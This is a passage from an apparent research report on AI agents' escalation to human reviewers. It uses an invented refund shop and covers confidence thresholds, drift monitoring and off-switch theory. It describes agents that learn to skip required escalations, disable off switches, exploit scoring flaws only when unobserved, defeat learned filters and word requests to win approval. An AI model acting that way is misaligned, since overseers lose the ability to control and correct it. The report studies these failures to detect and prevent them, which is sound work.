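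This method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's confidence. Removing it might also change the model's threshold, for example by making the model more cautious when it has no figure to rely on. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, there is separate evidence of overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before they started command-line tasks. Every model was overconfident, and Qwen3.5-9B was the worst, overestimating its success rate by 38 percentage points on one benchmark and 41 on a harder one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found Qwen3.5-9B overconfident in nearly every condition.

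Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, separated confidence from the decision more directly. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions without letting them abstain and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions again and allowed abstention. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy, was about 77%.

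They also changed confidence directly by altering the model's internal activity. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, they took the difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. Between the strongest push towards low confidence and the strongest push towards high confidence, abstention, the model's way of asking for help, fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

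The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and 26% to changes in how it turned confidence into a decision. So overconfidence and a shifted threshold can both reduce escalation in the same model. The experiment used trivia questions and a deliberate intervention, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how often it develops in deployed agents.

### Setting the threshold by instruction or training

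An operator might correct a wrong threshold by telling the agent what reviews and errors cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried this with an error that cost four times as much as a review, which makes the correct threshold 0.75. The figures below are the share of decisions that matched the cost rule.

| Model and setting | Costs not stated | Costs stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no extended reasoning | 62.0% | 63.9% |
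| Qwen3.5-9B, extended reasoning | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both the costs and room to reason about them to improve its score. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less and acted too often, so its score stayed the same. An agent can therefore become more skilled and still reduce its escalation by more than the added skill justifies. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences in the table mean little.

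*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result: models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty for errors rose. Models earned one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for an error. The same rule for setting the threshold applies here in different units, so a penalty of nine points gives a confidence threshold of 0.90. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence made almost no difference. But when the researchers applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence outside the model, scores on a very hard exam improved for all ten models listed. An operator can do the same by having the agent report its confidence and letting ordinary software decide whether the case goes to a person. Too few cases will still reach a person if the agent's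 estimates are too high.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too optimistic. This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding because a model could act on its confidence when the stakes are fixed, which Barkan and colleagues tested, yet fail to adjust its decisions when the stakes change, which Wang and colleagues tested.

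The contracts also show that an agent's threshold can move without retraining. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw the results of earlier contracts, it learned to accept only about half of those it was offered, which was the ideal share. Its predicted success rate fell much less than its acceptance rate, so it had become more cautious at a given level of confidence. Its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after similar experience.

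DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained a model to follow the rule. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and comparing the result with the cost of a review. The training covered three datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards, 98.3% to 100% of the model's decisions matched the rule, depending on the dataset and the wording of the costs. All of its decisions matched on the film dataset, which the researchers had left out of training.

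Without the accuracy signal, the match fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did correct arithmetic with it. When errors cost four times as much as reviews, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right. The training had taught the model to apply the correct threshold but not to judge its own accuracy. In the invented shop, an agent trained this way would still need a reliable estimate of its accuracy, based for example on its past error rate for each type of request.

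### Decisions during a long task

Each prediction task in *Act or Escalate?* has one yes-or-no answer, one chance to escalate, and costs fixed in advance. A deployed agent may take dozens of steps. The refund agent in the invented shop might search for an order, write to the courier and issue a partial credit before deciding the case. Some of these actions do more harm than others if they go wrong, and some cannot be undone. Escalating early might avoid wasted work, but the agent might find the missing fact if it keeps working.

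An agent deciding whether to escalate should estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Hathidara (2026) notes in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that whether a single step is correct may have no definite answer, because several routes can lead to success.

Shaikh's account, published in August 2026, describes how an agent could update its estimated chance of success during a task. The estimate starts at the agent's usual success rate. At each step, the software records a piece of evidence, such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. It then multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of how common that evidence is in successful runs to how common it is in failed runs. For example, a 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the evidence is twice as common in failed runs, the odds halve to 0.75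 to 1, and the chance falls to about 43%. The ratios have to come from earlier runs with known results, because a model can be confident and wrong.

At the last step, the agent escalates if its chance of success is below the reviewer's chance minus the ratio of the escalation penalty to the error penalty. If the reviewer is always right, this is the same threshold as before. Earlier in the task, waiting another step uses a little computing time but provides more evidence, so the best threshold can differ at each step. In Shaikh's simulation, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the task, then jumped to 0.75 at the end. An operator who applied one fixed threshold throughout could mistake this waiting for a failure to escalate.

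Much of the support for this account comes from simulation. Shaikh generated 40,000 artificial tasks in which the evidence behaved as the theory assumes. The best policy reached 96.0% accuracy while escalating 40% of tasks. In another simulation, some failing tasks produced the same evidence as successful ones. As the share of such failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% because more errors looked like successes. Overconfidence could therefore produce a reassuring decline in escalations while accuracy falls, but nobody observed this in a deployed agent.

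The only test on real models was small, a single run with one pair of models. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) attempted 257 programming tasks and could hand them to a version with 7 billion. It handed over 37% of the tasks, and the pair solved 74.7% overall, compared with 62.3% for the smaller model alone. Shaikh used a constant threshold, so the test does not show whether a threshold that changes from step to step works better in practice.

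Larger experiments raise doubts about how well an agent can predict partway through a task whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models report their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. On average, a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one 85% of the time at the end of a task, but no more than 60% of the time halfway through, where guessing would give 50%. Agents often changed their line of search, so their earlier confidence was about an approach they no longer used.

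This limits how useful a confidence threshold can be. Halfway through the research tasks, flagging runs with confidence below 0.9 caught 96% of those that later failed. But only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the flag barely helped predict failure. Results were better for command-line tasks, where the halfway figure was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that agents change direction less often in these tasks because their earlier actions leave lasting changes.

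Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a second copy of each model judge the progress of a coding agent on 100 software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell by a similar amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. An agent that escalated whenever this estimate dropped below a fixed threshold would therefore escalate more often as it worked, without becoming much better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite drift in earlier Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked when judging their own progress on a different set of software tasks. The direction of the drift seems to depend on the model, the tasks and whether the agent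 judges its own work, so an operator has to measure it for the agent in use.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. Hathidara rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for stating a confidence that matched its results on simulated household tasks. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it still completed as many tasks. Most of the improvement came from recognising at the start which tasks it would fail. The model still had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such training might be enough for deciding which cases an agent should take on, but may be less adequate for catching a case that goes wrong later. Correcting overconfidence should also raise the escalation rate, so a low rate is a poor target for training.

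### Why the rule does not settle questions of authority

Suppose the invented shop's agent has a 99% chance of being right about the $450 refund for the broken table. If a mistake would cost the full $450, acting without a review costs $4.50 on average, less than the $10 cost of a review. The agent should therefore pay the refund under the cost rule, although it should escalate under the shop's refund limit.

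The two conflict because the rule includes only the burden of review, the harm from an error and the chance of being right, not who is allowed to decide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the correct answer as the one the person would have chosen, so an agent that correctly predicts that staff would approve a refund counts as right, even though nobody has approved it.

The shop could try to express the limit as a higher cost of error. It would have to set that cost above $1,000 to make an agent with 99% accuracy escalate, and above $10,000 for one with 99.9% accuracy. Whatever figure it chose, an agent that was accurate enough, or merely confident enough, would still act alone.

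Another option is to charge the agent for acting without permission, even when its answer is right. With a charge of $20 and a review cost of $10, escalating is always cheaper. But if the agent treats a review as costing $30, acting on the table request appears cheaper at $24.50, including the charge, so the agent pays the refund. Treating the limit as a cost leaves it exposed to the same distortion that led the agent to ask fewer questions about doubtful cases.

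Before the agent compares costs, the shop therefore needs to check whether the agent is authorized to decide the request. A request above $200 goes to staff however confident the agent is, and the cost rule applies only to the rest. Without that check, even a model fine-tuned to follow the cost rule perfectly would refund the table without asking staff.

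## What counts as avoiding oversight, and what produces it

In the invented shop example, an agent that pays the $450 refund without asking staff has missed a required escalation. It may have misread the amount, the handoff tool may have been down, or its training may have rewarded closing cases without help. Only the last of these causes counts as avoiding oversight, and each needs a different fix.

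### A definition without intent

Agents count as avoiding oversight when they use an oversight or escalation channel less often in cases that still require it, and do so because skipping the channel helps them achieve what training or selection rewards.

The first part limits the term to particular cases. If the hypothetical refund agent stops asking about $150 refunds it understands, it is not avoiding oversight, since no rule reserves those refunds for staff. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that should let people switch them off. It states the requirement relative to specified circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different behaviour.

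The second part is a claim about causes, and *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) states it without referring to motives. The question is whether the learning method produces a different policy (the rule that links situations to actions) when the task stays the same but the supervisor intervenes differently. If the policy is the same whatever the supervisor does, the method is not teaching the agent to avoid supervision.

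| Why escalation fell | What happens to cases that need a person | What would restore escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The agent settles some of them alone | Removing the advantage of skipping |
| Incompetence | The agent fails to recognise some of them | Better information, or training in recognising them |
| Broken channel | The agent asks, but the request fails or never arrives | Repairing the channel |
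| Changed permission setting | The software stops asking for approval | Restoring the setting |
| Justified confidence | The agent still escalates them, but fewer cases need a person | Nothing needs restoring |

One of these causes can lead to another. If the handoff tool fails often enough, an agent with stored memory may record that asking does not work and stop trying. Repairing the tool will then not be enough. Incompetence is the hardest cause to distinguish from avoidance. Suppose the invented shop's agent confuses euros with dollars and fails to escalate some refunds above the limit. If it were only confused, it should also escalate some refunds below the limit. If nearly all its mistakes are missed handoffs, the reward for closing cases is a likelier explanation.

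### How skipping can pay

Avoidance can arise without anyone planning it. This happens when training or selection rewards a measure that escalation lowers, such as speed or the number of completed cases, and the agent can skip escalation and seldom be caught. Skipping it then scores better and becomes more common. *The Escalation Trap*, a practitioner's essay that offers no data, makes this argument about agents that learn to prefer completed actions to halted ones.

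Suppose the invented shop scores its agent by the share of requests it closes without waiting for staff. In the first month, the agent makes 1,200 escalations and scores 88%. Five months later, the agent that learned and the agent that skips the refund limit each make 500 escalations and score 95%. A third version, which learned as much as the first and skips the limit as often as the second, makes only 250 escalations and scores 97.5%. If the shop keeps the version with the highest score, it will keep the third, which skips the refund limit.

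A penalty for asking does not produce this result by itself. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, gave an agent such a penalty, and its requests for oversight fell without causing harm. The agent crosses a grid using a fixed route planner that does not account for newly added lava. At each step the agent either proceeds or asks, while a simulated overseer either trusts it or steps in. The overseer can act only if the agent asks, and when it steps in, it picks a random move that avoids the lava. The penalty is 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing, and 50 for entering lava. Both players share these penalties and learn by trial and error.

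At first, each intervened in about 50% of steps, and the violation rate was about 15%. By the end, the agent had learned where the danger was, and interventions had fallen to 28% and violations to zero. However, the score in this simulation included every violation. Asking and overseeing together carried a penalty of 0.2, so if the score had counted fewer than about one in 250 violations, skipping both steps would have scored better.

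The condition for skipping to pay is therefore roughly:

saving from not asking > chance of detection × penalty if caught

In the invented shop, each skipped handoff adds one closed case to the agent's score. If staff audit 1% of refunds, a penalty of ten closed cases lowers the score by only 0.1 of a case per skip on average, so the agent still gains by skipping. For skipping to lower the score on average, the penalty would have to exceed 100 closed cases, or staff would have to audit more often.

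Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers, who should not expect them to hold by default. The shop's scoring does not meet these conditions, because the agent's score goes up while the shop loses control over large refunds.

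The agent must also be able to skip the check. Software that blocks the payment tool above $200 would stop the invented agent from simply paying, but Langlois and Everitt describe two indirect ways around such a block. An agent may steer towards situations with less supervision, or change its behaviour so that the check does not trigger. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter. A software block is a strong defence if it depends on a simple fact, such as the payment amount, but a weaker one if it depends on a judgement the agent can influence.

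### Which training methods respond to intervention

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that whether interventions affect what an agent learns depends on the training method. In its example of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, and it earns nothing. If rain ends half of the trips, a trip earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot does better by staying inside. It learns to prefer the job that people do not interrupt, although nobody wanted to discourage the outdoor work and the robot has not touched its off switch. An operator who counted only interruptions would see an improvement.

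Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as part of the task. Whether the agent is safely interruptible then depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a situation from the best action available, even if a person prevents the agent from taking that action, so it is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually followed, so reward lost to interruptions affects its estimates. It becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update rule.

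The proofs rely on the agent continuing to explore every situation, and they describe the end result of learning rather than each step. They also don't settle whether methods that adjust a policy directly are safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists one family of these methods, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible by default. This matters for current agents because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, as Overman and Bayati did in a second experiment.

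Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to any case where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose because of a supervisor, a constraint or damage. In one of their tests, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, the reward is 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before a real attempt, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. The agent would receive a reward of 2 by choosing the real task and working honestly in both settings, but none of the tested methods produced an agent that did this.

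| Learning method | Task it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa, using its own intended next action | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Does not go there by choice | 1 |
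| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Only evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, produced different behaviour under inspection. Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so discovers the flaw in the scoring.

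A learning method that ignores interventions can also ignore harmful changes to its actions. In another test, Q-learning left its off switch alone, but it also drank whisky that made its later moves random. The two methods that avoided the whisky took such changes into account, and they disabled the switch. These results show that the training objective can determine whether an agent learns to avoid oversight. Because the environments were tiny, the results don't show how often a language-model agent will learn to avoid a check.

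### Agents whose weights do not change

One objection is that reinforcement cannot explain a decline over five months, because many deployed agents' weights stay fixed between releases. The model doesn't change when staff take two days to answer.

But operators also change an agent's instructions, stored memory and choice of model, and often judge these changes by results. Langlois and Everitt prove that any method that searches for the highest total reward, without regard to how the environment works, favours policies that take supervision into account. They had in mind automated methods such as evolution strategies. Picking the best of several sets of instructions has the same form, but applying their result to it is an inference. If the invented shop tries five versions and keeps the one that closes the most requests, it may keep one that plays down the refund limit, and nobody may notice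 why that version won.

Selection of this kind is much weaker than training because it is limited to the available versions. It can favour skipping oversight only if at least one version does so more than the others. Such a difference is easy to find when changing models, since escalation thresholds varied widely across the eight that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. Stored memory can have the same effect without the operator intending it, if a fast refund made without approval earns a high rating. Shao and colleagues' test of a coding agent shows that stored memory can have this effect, though nobody in that experiment was selecting for speed.

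Fixed weights make avoidance slower to develop and less certain, but do not rule it out. An operator can judge how likely it is from the history of changes. If the escalation rate fell after someone adopted new instructions because agents closed more cases with them, selection is a plausible cause. If the instructions, memory and model all stayed the same, the cause is probably a change in the work, the settings or the channel.

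### The off-switch game

A designer can try to give an agent a reason to welcome interventions instead of training it to ignore them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups work on shutdown into three approaches: making the agent indifferent to an intervention, making it act as if none will come, and making it uncertain about its goal. The third approach dates back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

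In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person it does not know for certain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while the person allows it or stops it. The robot tries to maximise value for the person, so its incentive to wait is

expected value if the person decides − the larger of (expected value of acting, 0)

In the invented refund agent's case, suppose the shop gains $20 from a correct refund and loses $100 from a wrong one. If a refund has a 90% chance of being correct, paying it at once is worth 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100, or $8 on average. If staff always decide correctly, they approve the good refunds and stop the bad ones, so asking them first is worth 0.9 × $20, or $18 on average, which is $10 more than paying at once.

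| Chance that the refund is right | Value of paying at once | Gain from asking if staff are always right | Gain if staff are wrong 10% of the time | Gain if staff approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8.00 | $10.00 | $7.20 | $0 |
| 99% | $18.80 | $1.00 | −$1.08 | $0 |
| 100% | $20.00 | $0 | −$2.00 | $0 |

Asking is free in the original game. If a review cost $10, as in the earlier example, the agent would break even at a 90% chance of being right, the same threshold as under the cost rule.

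Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse for a robot than acting, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The gain comes entirely from what the robot learns from the person's decision, so the incentive to wait shrinks towards zero as the robot's uncertainty does, and it can become negative if the person makes mistakes. Their example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

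An agent that learns from each answer therefore has less to gain from the next question. This is what an operator wants when the agent escalates because it lacks knowledge. But like the cost rule, the game explains deference as a way of getting information, so it cannot account for an agent's duty to ask when it lacks authority but already knows the answer.

Designers could keep an agent permanently uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence supports is less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that their game has only one round and one source of information. An agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more from them, and then decide.

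*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges the assumptions with scenarios in which errors in the robot's model of what people value remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. A designer who relies on the robot's uncertainty has to get that whole model right. Carey would rather rely on something smaller, such as a single verified module, which is similar to the authority check that the invented shop needs before its agent compares costs.

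*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI system that see different things, and proves that the system may then have reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. The refund agent, for instance, might have read a courier's record that staff cannot open, and expect them to reject refunds that the record supports. Giving staff more information does not always increase the agent's incentive to defer. *Human Control* (2023) derives conditions that guarantee compliance with shutdown requests in this kind of model. Two of these conditions are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and few workplaces meet either one.

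*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports that when people sometimes reason badly, the robot will leave its switch alone only if there is uncertainty. The paper leaves repeated interaction for later work, but that is the case that matters for an agent handling 10,000 requests a month.

In *The Veto Variable*, a theoretical single-author preprint, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. Clark argues that the chance of being overridden lowers such an agent's expected achievement of almost any goal, so the agent benefits from reducing that chance. This creates an incentive only if the agent has a worthwhile way to reduce overrides, and the argument establishes the incentive's direction but not its size. The argument does not cover agents that are uncertain about their goals, and Clark concedes that researchers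 disagree about how common settled goals are.

Deployed language models do not calculate any of these quantities explicitly, so the game is only a guide to the direction of the incentives. In one experiment consistent with the game, Kumaran and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards high confidence, and the model abstained far less often even though its accuracy had not improved.

### When reviewers make asking worth less

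The last column of the refund table is zero in every row because staff who approve everything never change the outcome. If asking has any downside, the agent then does better by skipping it, however uncertain it is. Slow staff have a similar effect if the score counts delays, because a request that isn't answered before the deadline only adds delay.

Careful reviewers can start making decisions automatically when they are overloaded. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge. An automatic guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan assumes the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, called their capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25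 reaches the floor after 65 reviews.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two-thirds of actions. As Turan states, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to data from human reviewers. One person labelled the actions, and the reviewers whose disagreements the paper measures were language models playing roles. The high failure rates also reflect a weak guard and a difficult set of actions. Anthropic's test is consistent with reviewer fatigue, since paid reviewers blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, but it does not establish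 the shape of the curve or the best escalation rate.

An overloaded review queue can lower an agent's escalation rate in two ways. *The Escalation Trap* describes the more visible one, in which the queue grows too long and somebody raises the threshold for escalating. The agent then decides more cases alone, although nobody has considered whether it should. This is a change in the agent's permissions, not avoidance. The second way is through training or selection on the agent's past results. If requests waited two days and were then approved, this will favour versions of the agent that ask less. In that case, retraining the agent without reducing the queue would leave the cause in place.

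The shop can't detect the problem from the approval rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that when people start to disagree with an agent less often, they may be giving in rather than responding to better work. It recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding careful oversight. If the shop judges staff by cases cleared per hour, they have the same reason to approve quickly as the agent has to skip asking.

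Turan's model also supports the safety argument for fewer escalations, since routine questions use up attention that dangerous cases need. But an agent that responds only to its score has no reason to drop the least important questions, so people should decide which ones to drop.

### Hard cases

Suppose the hypothetical agent has asked 1,000 times about a type of refund, staff have approved every one, and it stops asking. If it used to ask because it lacked knowledge, it may now be justifiably confident. If the reviewers are careful, 1,000 approvals suggest with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such refunds are wrong. If the reviewers stop only one bad refund in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the error rate could be as high as about 2%. If they approve everything, the agent has learned only that asking never changes the result.

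If those refunds were above the limit, the agent still had to ask. Whether stopping counts as avoidance depends on why it stopped, which can't be determined from the 1,000 approvals alone. The agent may have stopped because asking slowed it down and never affected its results, which is avoidance. Or it may have wrongly concluded that staff had waived the rule, and then a clear statement that the limit still applies should be enough to correct it.

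Next, suppose the agent collects 40 refunds above the limit and sends staff one list. The number of messages drops by 39, but all 40 cases still reach a person. If staff can see each refund and reject any of them, the agent is using the channel fully, and the shop should count cases rather than messages. Bundling may even leave staff more attention for the cases that need it. But staff are no longer deciding individual cases if they can only approve or reject the whole list, or if the list omits what they need to judge each refund. This becomes avoidance if the agent came to bundle requests because bundles were approved with less scrutiny.

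An agent that words its requests to win approval is harder to classify. It does not meet the definition of avoidance, because it still escalates every required case, so its escalation recall is 100% and its use of the channel has not fallen. But the pressure that produces avoidance can also produce this behavior, because a rejected refund lowers the agent's score much as a handoff does. Clark points out more generally that an agent can leave people's power to overrule it formally intact while making them less likely to use it. In the off-switch game, asking is valuable only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is good, and persuasive wording that works equally well for good and bad refunds weakens that dependence.

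Operators therefore need a separate measure for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, and tracking whether its style becomes more confident or easier to skim as users show signs of fatigue. A change in style alone proves little, because staff are also more likely to approve clear requests. The agent is misleading staff if its requests leave out facts that would have changed their decision.

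## Changes in which tools an agent uses

An agent can escalate as often as before but handle the remaining cases differently. Suppose a refund agent still escalates 12% of requests, but in the others it has begun to open customers' payment histories, where it used to read only the order. The change would appear in its tool-use distribution, the share of its calls that goes to each tool or kind of target over a fixed period.

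### Tools, targets and sequences

The simplest way to monitor tool use is to count calls by tool name. Most logs record the name, so an operator can easily compare each tool's share of calls in a given month with the baseline. However, the operator may learn little from the name about what the agent did, since a browser tool, for example, can read a page or submit a payment. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the agent, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools for operating a computer or browser drove the increase. Stein could not see whether anyone called the downloaded tools, so the figures describe the market rather than any particular agent.

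Sorting calls by target avoids some of this problem. The target is the file, account or address a call touches, along with the sensitivity of the data. Access to the payment histories would be visible even if the hypothetical refund agent reached them with the same database tool it uses for orders. Sorting by target works only if the log keeps the details of each call.

The sequence of calls matters too. If the invented agent checks an order, asks staff and then pays, staff make the decision. If it pays before asking, its shares of calls by tool and by target are the same, but the money is sent before staff can decide. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes comparing sequences by edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.

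*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system that checks the order of steps more directly. LivePlan reduces a coding agent's run to a sequence of phases, such as locating the bug, writing a patch and validating it. If the agent tries to submit a patch it has not validated, LivePlan can block the submission and send the agent advice. Coding agents solved 5 to 15 percentage points more tasks with LivePlan, depending on the model and the benchmark. Part of that gain came from a second model that wrote the advice, so the gain does not measure how reliably the rules detect a skipped phase. But the same kind of rule could detect a payment made before it was approved.

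### Measuring the distance between two months

Suppose the invented shop has a second agent, which deals with suppliers and makes 10,000 calls a month.

| Invented supplier agent | Baseline month | Current month | Relative change | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 60% | 58% | −3% | 0.001 |
| Write to a record | 25% | 32% | +28% | 0.017 |
| Ask a person | 10% | 3% | −70% | 0.084 |
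| Send a message | 5% | 7% | +40% | 0.007 |
| Population stability index | | | | 0.109 |

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom the bank built its credit model. It is a sum over all categories:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) reports that a population stability index below 0.1 is usually read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and above 0.25 as a substantial one. The supplier agent asks a person 70% less often, but its index is only 0.109, just above the threshold for a small change.

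These levels are conventions. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper level at 0.2 instead of 0.25. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the levels have no statistical justification, since the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each month with the average of the two:

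JS = ½ Σ [baseline × ln(baseline ÷ average) + current × ln(current ÷ average)]

It is 0 if the months are identical and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they have no category in common. For the supplier agent it is 0.013, or about 2% of the maximum.

A chi-squared test estimates whether chance could explain the difference. It compares each count with the count to expect if both months had the same underlying shares:

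χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

The supplier agent asked a person 1,000 times in one month and 300 in the other, so the expected count is 650 in each. Summed over all four categories and both months, the test statistic is about 500. With four categories, chance produces a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so 500 is strong evidence of a real change. But with enough data, the test also detects trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a closely related test rejects the hypothesis of no change when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%.

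To account for sample size, Ba multiplies the PSI by *nm* ÷ (*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of calls in the two months, and compares the result with the chi-squared limit. For the supplier agent, the result is 5,000 × 0.109, or 545, far above the limit of 7.8. If the agent made only 100 calls a month, the same shares would give 5.4, which chance could explain. At that volume, an agent that had not changed would exceed a PSI of 0.1 in roughly one month out of six.

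These calculations treat calls as independent, but a single task produces several related calls, so the shares vary more than the formulas predict. *AgentMark* (2026), a study of watermarks for agents, compared repeated runs of the same tasks with nothing changed between them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.07 to 0.08 for the agents' first steps. Over whole runs it reached 0.18 on one set of tasks and 0.46 on another, because small early differences led to different later steps. Those values compare runs task by task, so an operator cannot compare them with a monthly figure of 0.013. It is better to compare the monthly figure with the distance between ordinary weeks in the baseline period.

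### Why oversight calls need their own series

The supplier agent asks a person in one call out of ten, which makes the fall relatively easy to see. Other agents may use their oversight channels much less. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that a few tools account for most of the activity of the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, although both offer dozens. At six calls per request, only 2% of the invented refund agent's calls are escalations. A drop from 1,200 escalations to 500 gives a PSI of only 0.01, provided the other tools keep their proportions. Even if the agent escalated just ten cases a month, the PSI would be 0.095, still below the alert level.

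If the agent stops asking staff, the PSI becomes infinite, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. According to Ba, practitioners sometimes deal with this by setting that category's term to zero or merging categories. Suppose the 3% of the supplier agent's calls that still go to staff become reads. Setting the term to zero would then lower the agent's index from 0.109 to 0.024, so it would look more stable after it had stopped asking staff.

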